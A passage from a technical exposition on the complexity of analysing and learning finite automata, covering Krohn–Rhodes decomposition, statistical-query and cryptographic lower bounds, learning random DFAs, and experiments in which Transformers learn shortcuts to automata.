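Brandl and Simon, in *Complexity Analysis*, adapted the ring to show that deciding whether all the groups in an automaton are commutative is PSPACE-complete. A similar construction works for solvability. It places one automaton at each of the 60 elements of A₅ instead of in a ring, and uses two link symbols, each of which leads from an element to its product with one of two generators of A₅. If all 60 automata accept the same transcript, the combined machine generates A₅ and is non-solvable. Otherwise every word with a link symbol sends at least one starting state to the dead state, and only a proper subgroup of A₅ can permute the remaining states. Every such subgroup is solvable. Larger non-solvable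 groups whose proper subgroups are all solvable leave room for any number of automata, so deciding whether Theorem 2 applies to an arbitrary semiautomaton is PSPACE-hard.

### Testing an automaton and building a network

None of this affects the log-depth shortcut, whose weights follow directly from the transition table. The construction represents each symbol's function as a row of that table. The attention heads depend only on the sequence length T, and the feed-forward stage depends only on the number of states, because it composes any two rows the same way. A short program can therefore fill in all the weights. For an automaton with 1,000 states and sequences of 1,000 symbols, the network has 10 layers with roughly a million units each.

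This construction works even for the automata in Cho and Huynh's proof. The network tracks their states without error, and one can write its weights without knowing whether the automaton contains a counter.

For constant depth, the hardness of testing aperiodicity does not by itself show that finding the weights is hard. A method that computed a full decomposition would also solve the aperiodicity problem, because the decomposition shows which groups the automaton contains, but a method that only produced the weights of a working network might not, since we may be unable to read the groups off the weights.

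The network's size is a more immediate obstacle. At the width in Theorem 2, writing down the network for a large automaton would take too long even if finding it took no time.

The theorem also doesn't address the questions that matter for a single trained network, such as whether some four-layer network of width 512 simulates a given automaton at length 100.

### Automata that only permute their states

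If every symbol permutes the states, solvability is easy to test. Furst, Hopcroft and Luks (1980), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Permutation Groups*, gave a method that uses the same four-step combinations as Barrington's proof. These combinations generate a subgroup called the derived subgroup. A group is solvable if taking the derived subgroup repeatedly eventually leaves only the identity. For the shuffles of four objects, the successive groups have 24, 12, 4 and 1 elements. For five objects, the sizes are 120, 60, 60 and so on, because the 60-element group A₅ is its own derived subgroup.

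The method stores a table instead of listing the whole group. The first row has one permutation for each place that object 1 can reach. The second row has permutations that leave object 1 in place and move object 2, and so on. Every element of the group is a product of one entry from each row. For all the shuffles of 20 objects, the table has 210 entries and represents about 2.4 × 10^18 elements. Each derived subgroup that differs from the one before is at most half as large, so the process takes at most 61 rounds in this case.

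So having exponentially many functions isn't enough to make a problem hard. The table works because permutations have inverses. To test whether a permutation belongs to the group, the method undoes its effect on object 1, then on object 2, and so on, and checks whether anything is left over. This doesn't work for symbols that merge states, because their effect can't be undone. Bulatov, Kozik and colleagues (2016), in *The subpower membership problem for semigroups*, explain that deciding whether given symbols generate a given function takes polynomial time for permutations but is PSPACE-complete in general. It remains PSPACE-complete when the automaton is a set of separate three-state machines that all read the same input, but takes polynomial time when the machines have two states.

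Even when a quick test shows that an automaton's group is solvable, the shortcut network may be large. Liu and colleagues' width bound for a solvable group is proportional to the number of elements in the group. For example, if an automaton has 40 states in ten blocks of four, and its symbols can shuffle each block independently, the symbols generate 24^10, or about 6 × 10^13, permutations. Here it is easy to avoid such a large width by running ten small shortcuts in parallel, but the general construction has no step for finding such savings.

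### Computing a decomposition

Procedures for computing a Krohn–Rhodes decomposition have existed since the 1960s, so "non-constructive" is too strong a description of the theorem. The comparison with prime factorisation is still fair, because factorisation also has a simple procedure that becomes slow for large inputs. H. Paul Zeiger devised the best-known procedure for automata, called the holonomy method. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv (2015), in *Computational Holonomy Decomposition of Transformation Semigroups*, give a version that follows their implementation, the SgpDec package for the algebra system GAP.

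The method locates the current state within smaller and smaller sets of states. One of their examples has three states and two symbols, which we can call "flip" and "default". Flip swaps states 1 and 2 and leaves 3 alone. Default sends state 3 to state 2 and leaves the others alone. The first machine in the cascade records whether the state is 3 or in {1, 2}. If it is in {1, 2}, the second machine records which of the two it is.

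- On "flip", the first machine does nothing. The second swaps its value if the first is at {1, 2}.
- On "default", the first machine resets to {1, 2}. If it was at 3, the second machine resets to 2, and otherwise it does nothing.

The result is a memory followed by a resettable parity counter.

In general, the method collects every set of states that some word maps the full set onto. Two sets share a component of the cascade if words can map each onto the other. The groups come from words that map a set onto itself and rearrange its parts.

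There can be up to 2^|Q| such sets, so the worst-case running time is at least exponential in the number of states |Q|. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv point out that computing the decomposition is PSPACE-hard, because an automaton is aperiodic exactly when all the groups that the method finds are trivial. In practice they can handle semigroups with hundreds of thousands of elements, and they report that the number of states is a poor guide to how much computation is needed. One of their six-state examples generates 138 functions but needs only 19 of the 63 non-empty sets of states.

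The line of nine cells is also easy for this method, since the only sets that occur are its 45 unbroken stretches. But the cascade has eight levels, one for each length from nine cells down to two, while Theorem 3 gives a Transformer with two attention layers. A decomposition that is easy to compute may therefore give a much deeper network than necessary.

### The smallest number of groups

One could instead look for a cascade of groups and aperiodic machines that simulates the automaton with as few groups as possible. The smallest number of groups is the automaton's Krohn–Rhodes complexity. It is 0 for aperiodic automata, 1 for any group with more than one element, and n − 1 for the set of all functions on n states.

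For more than 50 years, nobody knew whether a computer could always compute this number. Any decomposition gives an upper bound, but there are infinitely many decompositions, so trying them one by one never proves that none has fewer groups. The known upper bounds can be far too high. For the partial permutations of n states, which may be undefined on some states but never merge two, a standard bound gives n − 1, although one group is enough.

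Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling (2021), in *Decidability of Krohn-Rhodes Complexity 1 for Finite Semigroups and Automata*, gave a procedure that decides whether an automaton's Krohn-Rhodes complexity is 1. They extended it to all values in *Decidability of Krohn-Rhodes complexity for all finite semigroups and automata* (2024), and their survey *Complexity of Finite Semigroups* (2025) outlines the proof. Decidability guarantees only that the procedure always finishes with the right answer. The general procedure can't run in polynomial time on all automata if PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, because deciding whether the complexity is 0 is the aperiodicity problem, which is PSPACE-complete.

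This number is also a poor predictor of depth. Parity and S₅ both have complexity 1, but only parity has a known constant-depth shortcut of polynomial width. The set of all functions on four states has complexity 3, but it also has such a shortcut because it is solvable.

### Small automata

These hardness results describe how the difficulty grows with the number of states, so they don't show that any particular small automaton is hard to analyze. With five states there are at most 5^5 = 3,125 functions, and a computer can list them all and find every group almost instantly. The line of nine cells generates only 213 functions, including the identity, out of 9^9 (about 387 million) possible ones. For the automata on which Liu and colleagues trained their networks, such as this line and S₅, anyone with the transition table can determine by brute force whether a constant-depth shortcut exists.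 Sequence length doesn't affect how long this takes, because the table stays the same.

A network in training doesn't have the table, however, only input sequences and their labels.

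## The hardness of learning an unknown automaton from examples

The standard definition of efficient learning from examples comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with a class of possible targets, such as all semiautomata with N states. One target in the class labels the examples, and the learner isn't told which one. The learner draws labelled examples at random and returns a predictor for new inputs. To be efficient, it must, for every target in the class and with probability at least 1 − δ, return a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Its running time must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. The predictor can take any form, including a trained Transformer or a transition table.

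The difficulty is usually in searching the possible automata rather than in getting enough examples. With five states and two symbols there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, transition tables, which a computer can check quickly. By a standard counting argument, about 2,100 examples are enough to ensure, with probability 99 per cent, that every table that fits them all is right on at least 99 per cent of new sequences. With 100 states, about 93,000 examples are enough, but there are 100^200 tables, far too many to check one by one, so an efficient learner needs a better way to search.

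### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns devised the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s to study learning that tolerates wrong labels. An SQ learner never sees an individual example. It chooses a tolerance τ and a function h that gives every labelled example (x, y) a number between −1 and 1, and it receives some value v with

|v − E[h(x, y)]| ≤ τ,

where E[h(x, y)] is the average of h over the whole distribution of data. For example, h might be 1 if the sequence ends in R and the final state is 3, and 0 otherwise. The answer is then the frequency of that combination, give or take τ. An efficient SQ learner makes at most polynomially many queries, and 1/τ is at most polynomial too. Anyone who has examples can answer a query by averaging h over roughly 1/τ² of them, about 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. Whatever an SQ learner can learn efficiently, a learner with examples can therefore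 learn efficiently too.

Gradient descent collects its information in much the same way. The gradient of the loss with respect to one weight θ is an average over the data, so it is the answer to one query. If the network's output is f(x) and the loss is the squared error, then

∂/∂θ E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[2 f(x) ∂f(x)/∂θ] − E[2 y ∂f(x)/∂θ],

and only the last term depends on the labels. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, used this to prove that gradient descent on the average over all the data cannot learn certain one-layer networks in polynomial time, whatever network of polynomial size it trains.

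Real training averages over a small batch, and a batch average carries information about the individual examples in it. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when this matters. In their model, each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the computer rounds it to a multiple of ρ. The result depends on ρ and on the batch size b:

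- If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Rp/δ), where R is the number of training steps and p the number of weights, gradient descent can learn nothing that an SQ learner cannot.
- If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any efficient learner that uses examples, including learners that no SQ method can match.
- Between these two ranges, its power is not settled.

The first range requires very large batches. If ρ is 1/256, then 1/ρ² is 65,536. For a run of 100,000 steps on a million weights, with δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 30, so the batch needs about two million examples times the theorem's constant. A batch of 64 is in the second range when ρ is below 1/512. By these formulas, training with 32-bit numbers and a few hundred examples per batch is well inside the second range, where the theorem puts no limit on gradient descent.

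The imitation extracts single examples from a batch. One query returns the share of the batch that begins with a given string of bits. If the error is less than 1/(2b), rounding gives the exact number of such examples. The procedure lengthens the string, using a fresh batch each time, until only one example in the batch matches. Further queries on that batch give the example's remaining bits. After enough rounds, the procedure has a full set of examples and can run any algorithm on them.

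This requires a network built for the purpose, with a special activation function and starting weights that encode the other learner's program. The theorem gives no reason to expect the same of a Transformer with random starting weights. An SQ lower bound is therefore evidence about ordinary training, not proof. Goel and colleagues explain that a proof is out of reach for now because gradient descent on single examples can imitate every polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional lower bound for it would prove P ≠ NP.

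### Parity on a hidden subset

Parity on a hidden subset is the classic example of a problem that is hard to learn from averages. The input is N random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set S are 1. The learner has to find S among 2^N possible sets, or at least predict the labels.

Any two of these targets are uncorrelated. For two different sets S and S′, the labels differ exactly when an odd number of the bits that belong to only one of the sets are 1. Flipping one such bit switches the labels between agreeing and disagreeing, so they agree on exactly half of all inputs. With N = 3, for instance, the parities of bits {1, 2} and bits {2, 3} agree when bits 1 and 3 are equal, which is true for four of the eight inputs. A guess with 99 of 100 positions right is therefore correct on half of all inputs, the same as a guess with every position wrong, so its accuracy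 doesn't show that it is close.

The same holds for queries other than guesses. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and φ is any function of the input with values between −1 and 1. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) shows that the mean squared correlation of φ with the 2^N parities is at most 2^−N, so the squares add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities therefore have a correlation with φ larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, the answer that would be correct for random labels is within the tolerance τ.

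If every query gets that answer and the tolerance is 0.001, each query rules out at most a million sets. For N = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10^30 sets, so the learner needs on the order of 10^24 queries. This bound does not depend on any unproven assumption, because it counts queries rather than computing time.

A learner that sees the examples themselves can solve the problem easily. Let s_i be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 if not. Each example (x, y) is then a linear equation

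x_1 s_1 + x_2 s_2 + … + x_N s_N = y (modulo 2),

and slightly more than N random examples usually determine every s_i. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, takes about N³ steps, or a million for N = 100. It combines individual examples exactly, so a few wrong labels can ruin the result. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting* lists it as the one notable exception to the rule that known learning methods also work with statistical queries.

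An automaton can compute such a parity with 2N + 1 states. It has a start state, plus two states for each of the N positions to record whether the parity so far is even or odd. A 1 at a position in S flips the parity, and any other input leaves it unchanged. The class of all automata with 2N + 1 states therefore contains every hidden-subset parity, so no efficient SQ learner can learn this class from uniformly random inputs with one label at the end.

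If S has only k members, where k is much smaller than N, the problem is easier, but a similar gap remains. About k·log N examples contain enough information, yet an SQ learner needs on the order of N^k queries. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient descent with this limit by training many kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. For each kind of network, and for batches from 1 to 1,024 examples, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs. Small Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 and the Adam optimiser.

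In most runs the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell suddenly. A random search would have finished very early in some runs, but none did in a million trials, so luck does not explain the drop. Barak and colleagues proved for simplified networks that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start. Training slowly amplifies this difference long before the error falls.

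The number of steps grew like N raised to a multiple of k, roughly in line with the SQ bound, even though the batches were far too small for the equivalence theorem of Abbe and colleagues to apply. On larger problems the growth was faster. These experiments suggest that ordinary gradient descent behaves much like an SQ learner on parities, even if a specially built network could do better. They also show that an SQ bound rules out little when the problem is small, since 30 bits with four relevant ones allow only 27,405 possible sets.

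Two members of the team, Surbhi Goel and Cyril Zhang, then worked with Liu on *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, which appeared three months later. Its parity task includes every bit in the parity and labels every position, so the model does not have to search for a subset of relevant bits.

### Semiautomata that swap states

The parity automaton is hard to learn because it contains a hidden function. Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025), in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, asked whether the transitions of a semiautomaton alone can make it hard to learn. Their learner sees a uniformly random word, a uniformly random starting state and the final state, but none of the states in between.

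To show that this is hard, they construct a large family of machines that averages cannot tell apart:

1. Take N states. For each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs of states, create k symbols.
2. To make a machine, toss a fair coin for every symbol. If it lands heads, the symbol swaps its two states. If it lands tails, the symbol does nothing.
3. Repeat this until there are N! machines, all with the same states and symbols.

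The idea for this randomised construction came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rest of the proof shows that any two of the machines look unrelated when we compare their final states after both start in the same random state and read the same random word. If these states were independent, they would agree with probability 1/N.

After t symbols, the first machine has applied some permutation P_t to the states and the second has applied P′_t. Both permutations start as the identity. Each symbol has a pair of states, which it swaps in both machines, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each case covers about a quarter of the symbols. The pair (P_t, P′_t) therefore follows a random walk on pairs of permutations, and about half of the steps change only one of the two.

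There are (N!)² pairs of permutations, too many to follow one by one. But the probability of agreement depends only on a small part of the walk. Giapitzakis and colleagues use representation theory, which describes the elements of a group by matrices, to derive

P_agree = 1/N + (1/N) v·(M^T v).

Here M is a matrix with (N − 1)² rows that describes the average effect of one random symbol on the two machines. M^T is the T-th power of M, where T is the word length, and v is a fixed vector with squared length N − 1. If M shrinks every vector by some factor, the second term shrinks by that factor with each symbol.

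Averaged over the coin tosses, the matrix multiplies lengths by at most 1 − 1/(N − 1). The actual matrix for two particular machines differs a little from this average, but with enough symbols the difference is small for all pairs of machines at once. If k is of order N ln N, which gives about N³ ln N symbols in total, every pair satisfies

|P_agree − 1/N| ≤ (1 − 1/(2N))^T,

except with probability at most e^(−N ln N) over the coin tosses. Words of length 2N·ln(N!), which is of order N² ln N, are long enough to bring the error down to 1/N!.

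With ten states, there are 10! = 3,628,800 machines. The formula for k gives 1,046 symbols for each of the 45 pairs of states, or 47,070 symbols in total. Each symbol of the word multiplies the bound on the error by 0.95. The bound is 0.36 after 20 symbols and 0.006 after 100, and after 295 it is below 1/10!, or about 0.0000003. For words at least that long, any two of the machines agree on almost exactly 10 per cent of random inputs, as two random guesses would.

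The number of such nearly uncorrelated targets is the SQ dimension. If it is at least d and there are N possible answers, an SQ learner with tolerance τ needs, in the worst case, at least

(d − 1)(dτ² − N) / (2d(N − 1))

queries. For d = N!, this number grows faster than any polynomial in N unless τ shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. The theorem needs no unproven assumption. Putting numbers into the formulas shows how quickly the bound takes effect:

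| States N | Machines N! | Symbols | Word length | Queries needed at tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 4,210 | 46 | no bound |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 47,070 | 295 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 487,350 | 1,673 | 6.4 × 10^12 |

The theorem is asymptotic and rules out very little for small machines. Its bound has almost no practical effect at ten states but is prohibitive at twenty.

As with parities, individual examples are far more informative than averages. Each example rules out about nine-tenths of the wrong machines in the ten-state family, so ten examples almost always leave only the right one. A computer could find it by trying all 3.6 million machines. This search is no longer feasible with 20 states, and the theorem does not settle whether another method that uses individual examples would be fast.

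The hard family also needs a very large alphabet. Giapitzakis and colleagues prove that their construction requires words of length on the order of N² ln N, and that this length is sufficient. They leave open whether semiautomata with smaller alphabets or shorter words are hard, and suggest that some such classes may be efficiently learnable. An earlier SQ bound, for composing k hidden permutations with k permutations given in the input, concerns a more restricted class in which the rule changes from step to step. Giapitzakis and colleagues conclude from their theorem that gradient training may not be enough for a Transformer to learn semiautomata in general from uniformly random data. This conclusion relies on the link between SQ learning and gradient descent, which Abbe and colleagues proved only for very large batches or coarse rounding.

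### Theorems about every efficient learner

The SQ bounds do not apply to a learner with access to individual examples. Kearns and Valiant proved a limit that also applies to this learner, but their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore produce any number of labelled examples by encrypting random bits, with the encrypted message as the input and the original bit as the label. A learner that predicted the labels of new messages even slightly better than chance would be decrypting without the key. Kearns and Valiant showed that an automaton of polynomial size can do the decryption if the input is written out in a suitably long and repetitive form. Since such an automaton exists for every key, an efficient learner for automata would break the encryption.

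*Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) restates the theorem for automata that accept only strings of one fixed length. If an efficient learner could do slightly better than chance on these, there would be efficient ways to invert RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, and to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The learner can use any kind of predictor, including a neural network. But the theorem doesn't apply to uniformly random words, because the inputs in the proof are encrypted messages in a special format.

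The theorem assumes that ordinary computers cannot solve these two problems efficiently, and no result published in 2026 gives a way to do so. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. The theorem does not depend on lattice problems, which underlie newer encryption standards, so attacks on those problems do not affect it.

Richer labels make learning trivial for some classes. In next-symbol prediction, the learner sees only accepted strings, but after every prefix it gets labels showing whether the prefix is itself an accepted string and, for each possible next symbol, whether any accepted string continues that way. Suppose the accepted strings are those in which bit 2 is 1 and bit 4 is 0. In any accepted string, the labels after the first bit show that a 0 cannot follow, and the labels after the third show that a 1 cannot follow. The labels after the other bits allow both symbols,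 so a single string is enough to find the rule.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that this does not help with automata in general. They take an automaton A for strings of length N and build a new one for strings of length N + 1, which accepts a string if its last bit is 1 or if A accepts its first N bits. Before position N, either symbol can follow any prefix in some accepted string, because ending with a 1 always works. The labels at these positions are therefore the same for every string and carry no information. At position N, one label shows whether a 0 can follow, which is true exactly when A accepts the first N bits.

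The extra labels thus add nothing to the single accept-or-reject label of the ordinary problem, so an efficient learner from next-symbol labels would also be an efficient learner from accept-or-reject labels. The construction adds at most N + 1 states, and the assumptions are those of Kearns and Valiant. The same researchers had argued in an earlier workshop paper that next-symbol labels made efficient learning possible, but later found that the argument was wrong. State labels are a different kind of supervision because they identify the machine's current state, not only which symbols may follow.

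### The smallest automaton that fits the data

Another line of work studies how to find the smallest automaton that agrees with a given set of labelled strings. In 1978, E Mark Gold and Dana Angluin each proved that this problem is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1993 that the smallest automaton is also hard to approximate. If it has m states, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding an automaton that agrees with the strings and has at most m^c states, for any constant c.

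The proofs need a carefully chosen set of strings, but the problem remains hard on much simpler data. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton with at most m states fits a single string of 0s and 1s with an accept or reject label after every symbol.

The proof converts graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour, into a problem about automata. An earlier version by Chenyi Zhang, which contains the main idea, uses one symbol for each point and one for each line between two points. Each string made of a single point symbol is labelled "reject". For each line, the string "first point, line" is labelled "accept" and "second point, line" is labelled "reject". If the two points led to the same state, the line symbol would have to lead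 from it to both an accepting and a rejecting state. Connected points therefore need different states, and these states act as colours. For a triangle, the smallest automaton has four states, three for the colours and one for the start.

Dumitru and colleagues write the symbols in binary and join all the strings into one, with a long run of zeros before each. Every zero in a run is labelled "accept" except the last, which is labelled "reject". A small automaton has room for only one chain of states with this pattern, so it must end every run in the same state. This has the same effect as restarting the automaton before each string, so the colouring argument works as before.

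An automaton that fits such data is always easy to find, because one can use a new state for every symbol of the string. Finding a small one is hard, and its small size is what would justify confidence in its predictions for new strings. The theorem does not apply to learners that may use a larger automaton than necessary or a different kind of predictor. It also leaves open whether approximation is hard when the data are a single string, because the proof does not rule out an efficient method that always finds an automaton at most twice the smallest size.

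These results depend on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The autumn 2026 proofs of L = BPL and VP ≠ VNP do not settle whether it is true.

### Random automata

These theorems all concern the worst case, so they imply little about a typical automaton. A random automaton with n states and two letters has 2n transitions, each leading to a state chosen uniformly at random.

Kontorovich (2009) announced in *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* that random automata are efficiently learnable, but withdrew the paper after Dana Angluin and Lev Reyzin found an error. Angluin, Eisenstat and colleagues (2010) then proved in *Lower Bounds on Learning Random Structures with Statistical Queries* that statistical query (SQ) learners fail on random automata if an adversary chooses the distribution of the input words. They proved this by finding a hidden-subset parity inside the random automaton and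 choosing inputs that expose it. They left open whether SQ learners can succeed when the words are uniformly random.

Fish and Reyzin (2017), in *Open Problem*, reported that this problem still had no non-trivial lower bound and no algorithm faster than brute force. The only progress was on an easier version, in which the learner sees which state each word reaches. Angluin and Chen's *Learning a Random DFA from Uniform Strings and State Information* gave an SQ algorithm for random automata in this setting.

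*Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, November 2026) gives an algorithm that learns from random words, each labeled only with whether the automaton accepts it. For any fixed β, the algorithm works for all random transition tables except a fraction that shrinks faster than n^(−β). If it works for a table, it does so with any starting state and any choice of accepting states. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in n, the word length and 1/ε.

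The central difficulty is that the states are hidden. To find out whether two states are different, one would like to test several continuations from the same state, but each word shows the result of only one. Cheng solves this by comparing averages:

1. Write the labels as +1 and −1. Choose a short word w and a continuation g, and average the labels of all training words that end in w followed by g.
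2. Do the same for w and a second continuation h, multiply the two averages, and average the products over all words w of length ℓ. Call the result J_ℓ. It describes two independent runs that read the same w and then different continuations.
3. By the end of w, some of these pairs of runs have reached the same state and will stay together for as long as they read the same letters. The others are still in different states. Going from length ℓ to ℓ + 1 reduces the share of separate pairs by a factor x but hardly changes where those pairs are.
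4. Calculate (J_{ℓ+1} − x·J_ℓ)/(1 − x). The contributions of the separate pairs nearly cancel, which leaves the average product for two continuations from the same state.

The algorithm uses many such products to work out which states exist, where each letter leads and which states accept. A separate procedure handles tables in which a run can get trapped in a small set of states.

The polynomial is far too large for practical use. In a simpler version of the algorithm, the first batch alone needs about n^573,722 examples for words of length n. Cheng also tested the state-reconstruction step on 61 random automata with 6, 10 or 16 states, using exact averages instead of averages estimated from examples. The step recovered 58 of them. In the other three, some pairs of states never merge.

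This result differs from the hard cases because runs merge. In a typical random automaton, two runs that start in different states and read the same random letters reach the same state after about n letters on average, so the final state depends mainly on the last part of the word. Fish and Reyzin had conjectured that merging happens even faster, which would have given a faster algorithm by another route. Cheng refuted their conjecture by showing that a fraction of about e^(−c) of all words of length cn, or about 37 per cent for c = 1, still keeps two given states apart.

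In the family of Giapitzakis and colleagues, every symbol either swaps two states or does nothing. These permutations never merge states, so the effect of the first symbol persists to the end of the word. The effect of each relevant bit in a hidden-subset parity also persists to the end. Cheng's theorem covers random automata with two letters, almost all of which merge states, so it is consistent with hardness for automata that only permute them.

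Angluin and colleagues' open question was about SQ learners, while Cheng's theorem is about learners that see examples. The two are close, because statistical queries could supply the averages in the four steps above. The words w and the continuations are only about log n letters long, so each combination occurs often enough for a polynomially small tolerance to suffice. It is also open whether the method extends to alphabets with more than two letters.

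## What standard training finds

Early results were discouraging. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained Transformers to recognise regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata accept. The Transformers failed on several of these languages, although recurrent networks were known to do well on them. On parity, a Transformer without positional encodings got no test sequence completely right.

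Two years later, Liu and colleagues trained Transformers on a wider range of machines and got the opposite result. They attributed the difference on parity to network size. The earlier Transformers had at most 4 layers, 4 heads and vectors of 32 numbers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the parity test without position codes, but with 8 layers, 8 heads and vectors of 512 numbers, the networks got some sequences completely right.

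The earlier labels were also less informative, because they showed only whether a string was acceptable so far, not which state the automaton was in. The position code mattered too. Liu and colleagues found that one language from the 2020 study, which consists of repetitions of "abab", was hard to learn with a code that grows in proportion to the position, but easy with a code made of sine waves, which can repeat at the same interval as the pattern.

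### Nineteen machines at length 100

Liu and colleagues' main experiment covers 19 semiautomata. Nine are commutative counters, of which seven count modulo 2 through 8 and the other two track two and three parities side by side. Two describe the car on a circular track, one with three places and one with four. Four keep track of shuffles from the groups A₄, S₄, A₅ and S₅. Another tracks products in the quaternion group Q₈, whose eight elements ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k multiply by the rules i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. The last three, which contain no groups, are the bounded line with four cells, the same line with nine, and a reader of nested brackets that remembers which are open, up to four deep.

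The networks follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 8 attention heads, vectors of 512 numbers and a feed-forward width of 512. Liu and colleagues varied the depth from 1 to 16 layers and trained 20 networks for each machine and depth, for a total of 6,080 runs. Every batch held 16 new random sequences of 100 symbols, with the true state as the target at every position. Each run used between 600,000 and 5 million sequences and took up to ten hours on one graphics processor.

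A network that gets nearly all 100 states right must do much of the work in parallel. It could not succeed by memorising sequences, because each machine has more than 10^30 possible ones. Looking up a few symbols in each layer would also fail. With eight possible shuffles, a width of 512 is enough for a table of three shuffles at a time, so sixteen layers would reach only position 48.

The test used 2,048 new sequences of the same kind, and the score is the share of their 204,800 positions at which the network predicted the right state. This measure is more lenient than the share of sequences that are entirely correct. At 99 per cent, a network makes one mistake per sequence on average, and if mistakes were independent, only 37 per cent of sequences would have none. The published figures have one decimal place, so a score of 100 per cent could include up to about a hundred wrong positions.

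A low score can mean that a network tracks only the early states, which are easy. The best seven-layer network for S₅ scored 32.8 per cent. A network that tracked S₅ correctly for the first 30 of 100 symbols and then guessed among the 120 possible orders would score about 31 per cent.

### The best run and the typical run

On each of the 19 machines, at least one network scored above 99 per cent. Machines without groups were the easiest. One layer was enough for the brackets and the four-cell line, and two layers for the nine-cell line. A two-layer network reached 99.8 per cent on parity, and a three-layer network reached 100 per cent on the car on a track of four places, whose group D₈ has eight elements.

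Q₈ has eight elements, as D₈ does, but the best score on it rose from 73.5 per cent at five layers to 99.3 per cent at six. Liu and colleagues point out that their constructions predict this difference. D₈ splits into rotations and a reversal, which a network can track in two stages, as it can for S₃. Q₈ has no such split, because every subgroup except the identity contains −1, so their construction has to embed it in a larger group.

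The large permutation groups needed the most layers. Accuracy on S₅ reached 86.3 per cent at nine layers and first passed 99 per cent at thirteen.

Each of these figures is the best of 20 runs. The medians, which Liu and colleagues report in an appendix, are often much lower. The median for S₅ at nine layers was 40.1 per cent, less than half the best score, and the median for parity at two layers was 83.0 per cent. The table gives the best score and then the median, in per cent.

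| Machine | States | 7 layers | 10 layers | 13 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 100 / 84.8 | 100 / 94.5 | 100 / 90.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Three parities (C₂×C₂×C₂) | 8 | 98.2 / 63.8 | 100 / 59.0 | 91.7 / 59.5 | 80.6 / 48.4 |
| Q₈ | 8 | 100 / 84.7 | 100 / 98.1 | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.4 |
| A₄ | 12 | 90.9 / 60.0 | 99.1 / 74.1 | 99.7 / 88.2 | 100 / 98.5 |
| S₄ | 24 | 50.8 / 36.6 | 97.1 / 71.0 | 99.9 / 91.0 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
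| A₅ | 60 | 100 / 77.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| S₅ | 120 | 32.8 / 29.4 | 94.8 / 59.0 | 99.3 / 91.2 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Liu and colleagues chose the best run because they wanted to know whether gradient descent can find a shortcut at all, not how reliably it does so. A best run above 99 per cent shows that it can, but is little evidence of how often it does. If one run in twenty succeeds, a set of 20 runs contains at least one success about 64 per cent of the time. For the same reason, a poor best run is only weak evidence that gradient descent cannot find a shortcut, since the next run might have worked.

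Keeping the best run is fair, though, because anyone who can generate training sequences can also generate new test sequences to see which network succeeded. Picking the best run also barely inflates its score. When Liu and colleagues tested one parity network on ten separate test sets, the standard deviation was 0.031 percentage points. Repeating the training takes 20 times as much compute, which is manageable here. Whether it stays manageable for larger machines depends on how quickly the share of successful runs shrinks, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

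Training curves varied widely between runs, and in some runs accuracy fell as training went on, so the failures were not simply due to stopping too early. Liu and colleagues tried several standard remedies. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped on the circular track and Q₈ but hurt on the brackets and the bounded line. Keeping a running average of recent weights generally helped. They also saw good results on most machines with sequences longer than 100 symbols, but training became too unstable and compute-intensive to pursue.

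Whether a machine has a constant-depth shortcut is a poor guide to how often training succeeds on it. A machine that tracks three parities at once has a commutative group, so one layer is enough in principle, and extra layers could pass their input on unchanged. Yet the best score on it fell from 100 per cent at ten layers to 80.6 per cent at sixteen. The median at sixteen layers was 48.4 per cent, close to the 50 per cent a network would score by getting two of the three bits right and guessing the third. At the same depth, more than half of the runs on S₅, the hardest machine in theory, scored about 99 per cent.

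### Why A₄ needed more layers than A₅

A₅ needed fewer layers than A₄ or S₄ to pass 99 per cent, even though they are solvable and it is not. Its best score was 98.8 per cent at six layers and 100 per cent at seven, while A₄ first passed 99 per cent at ten layers and S₄ at thirteen.

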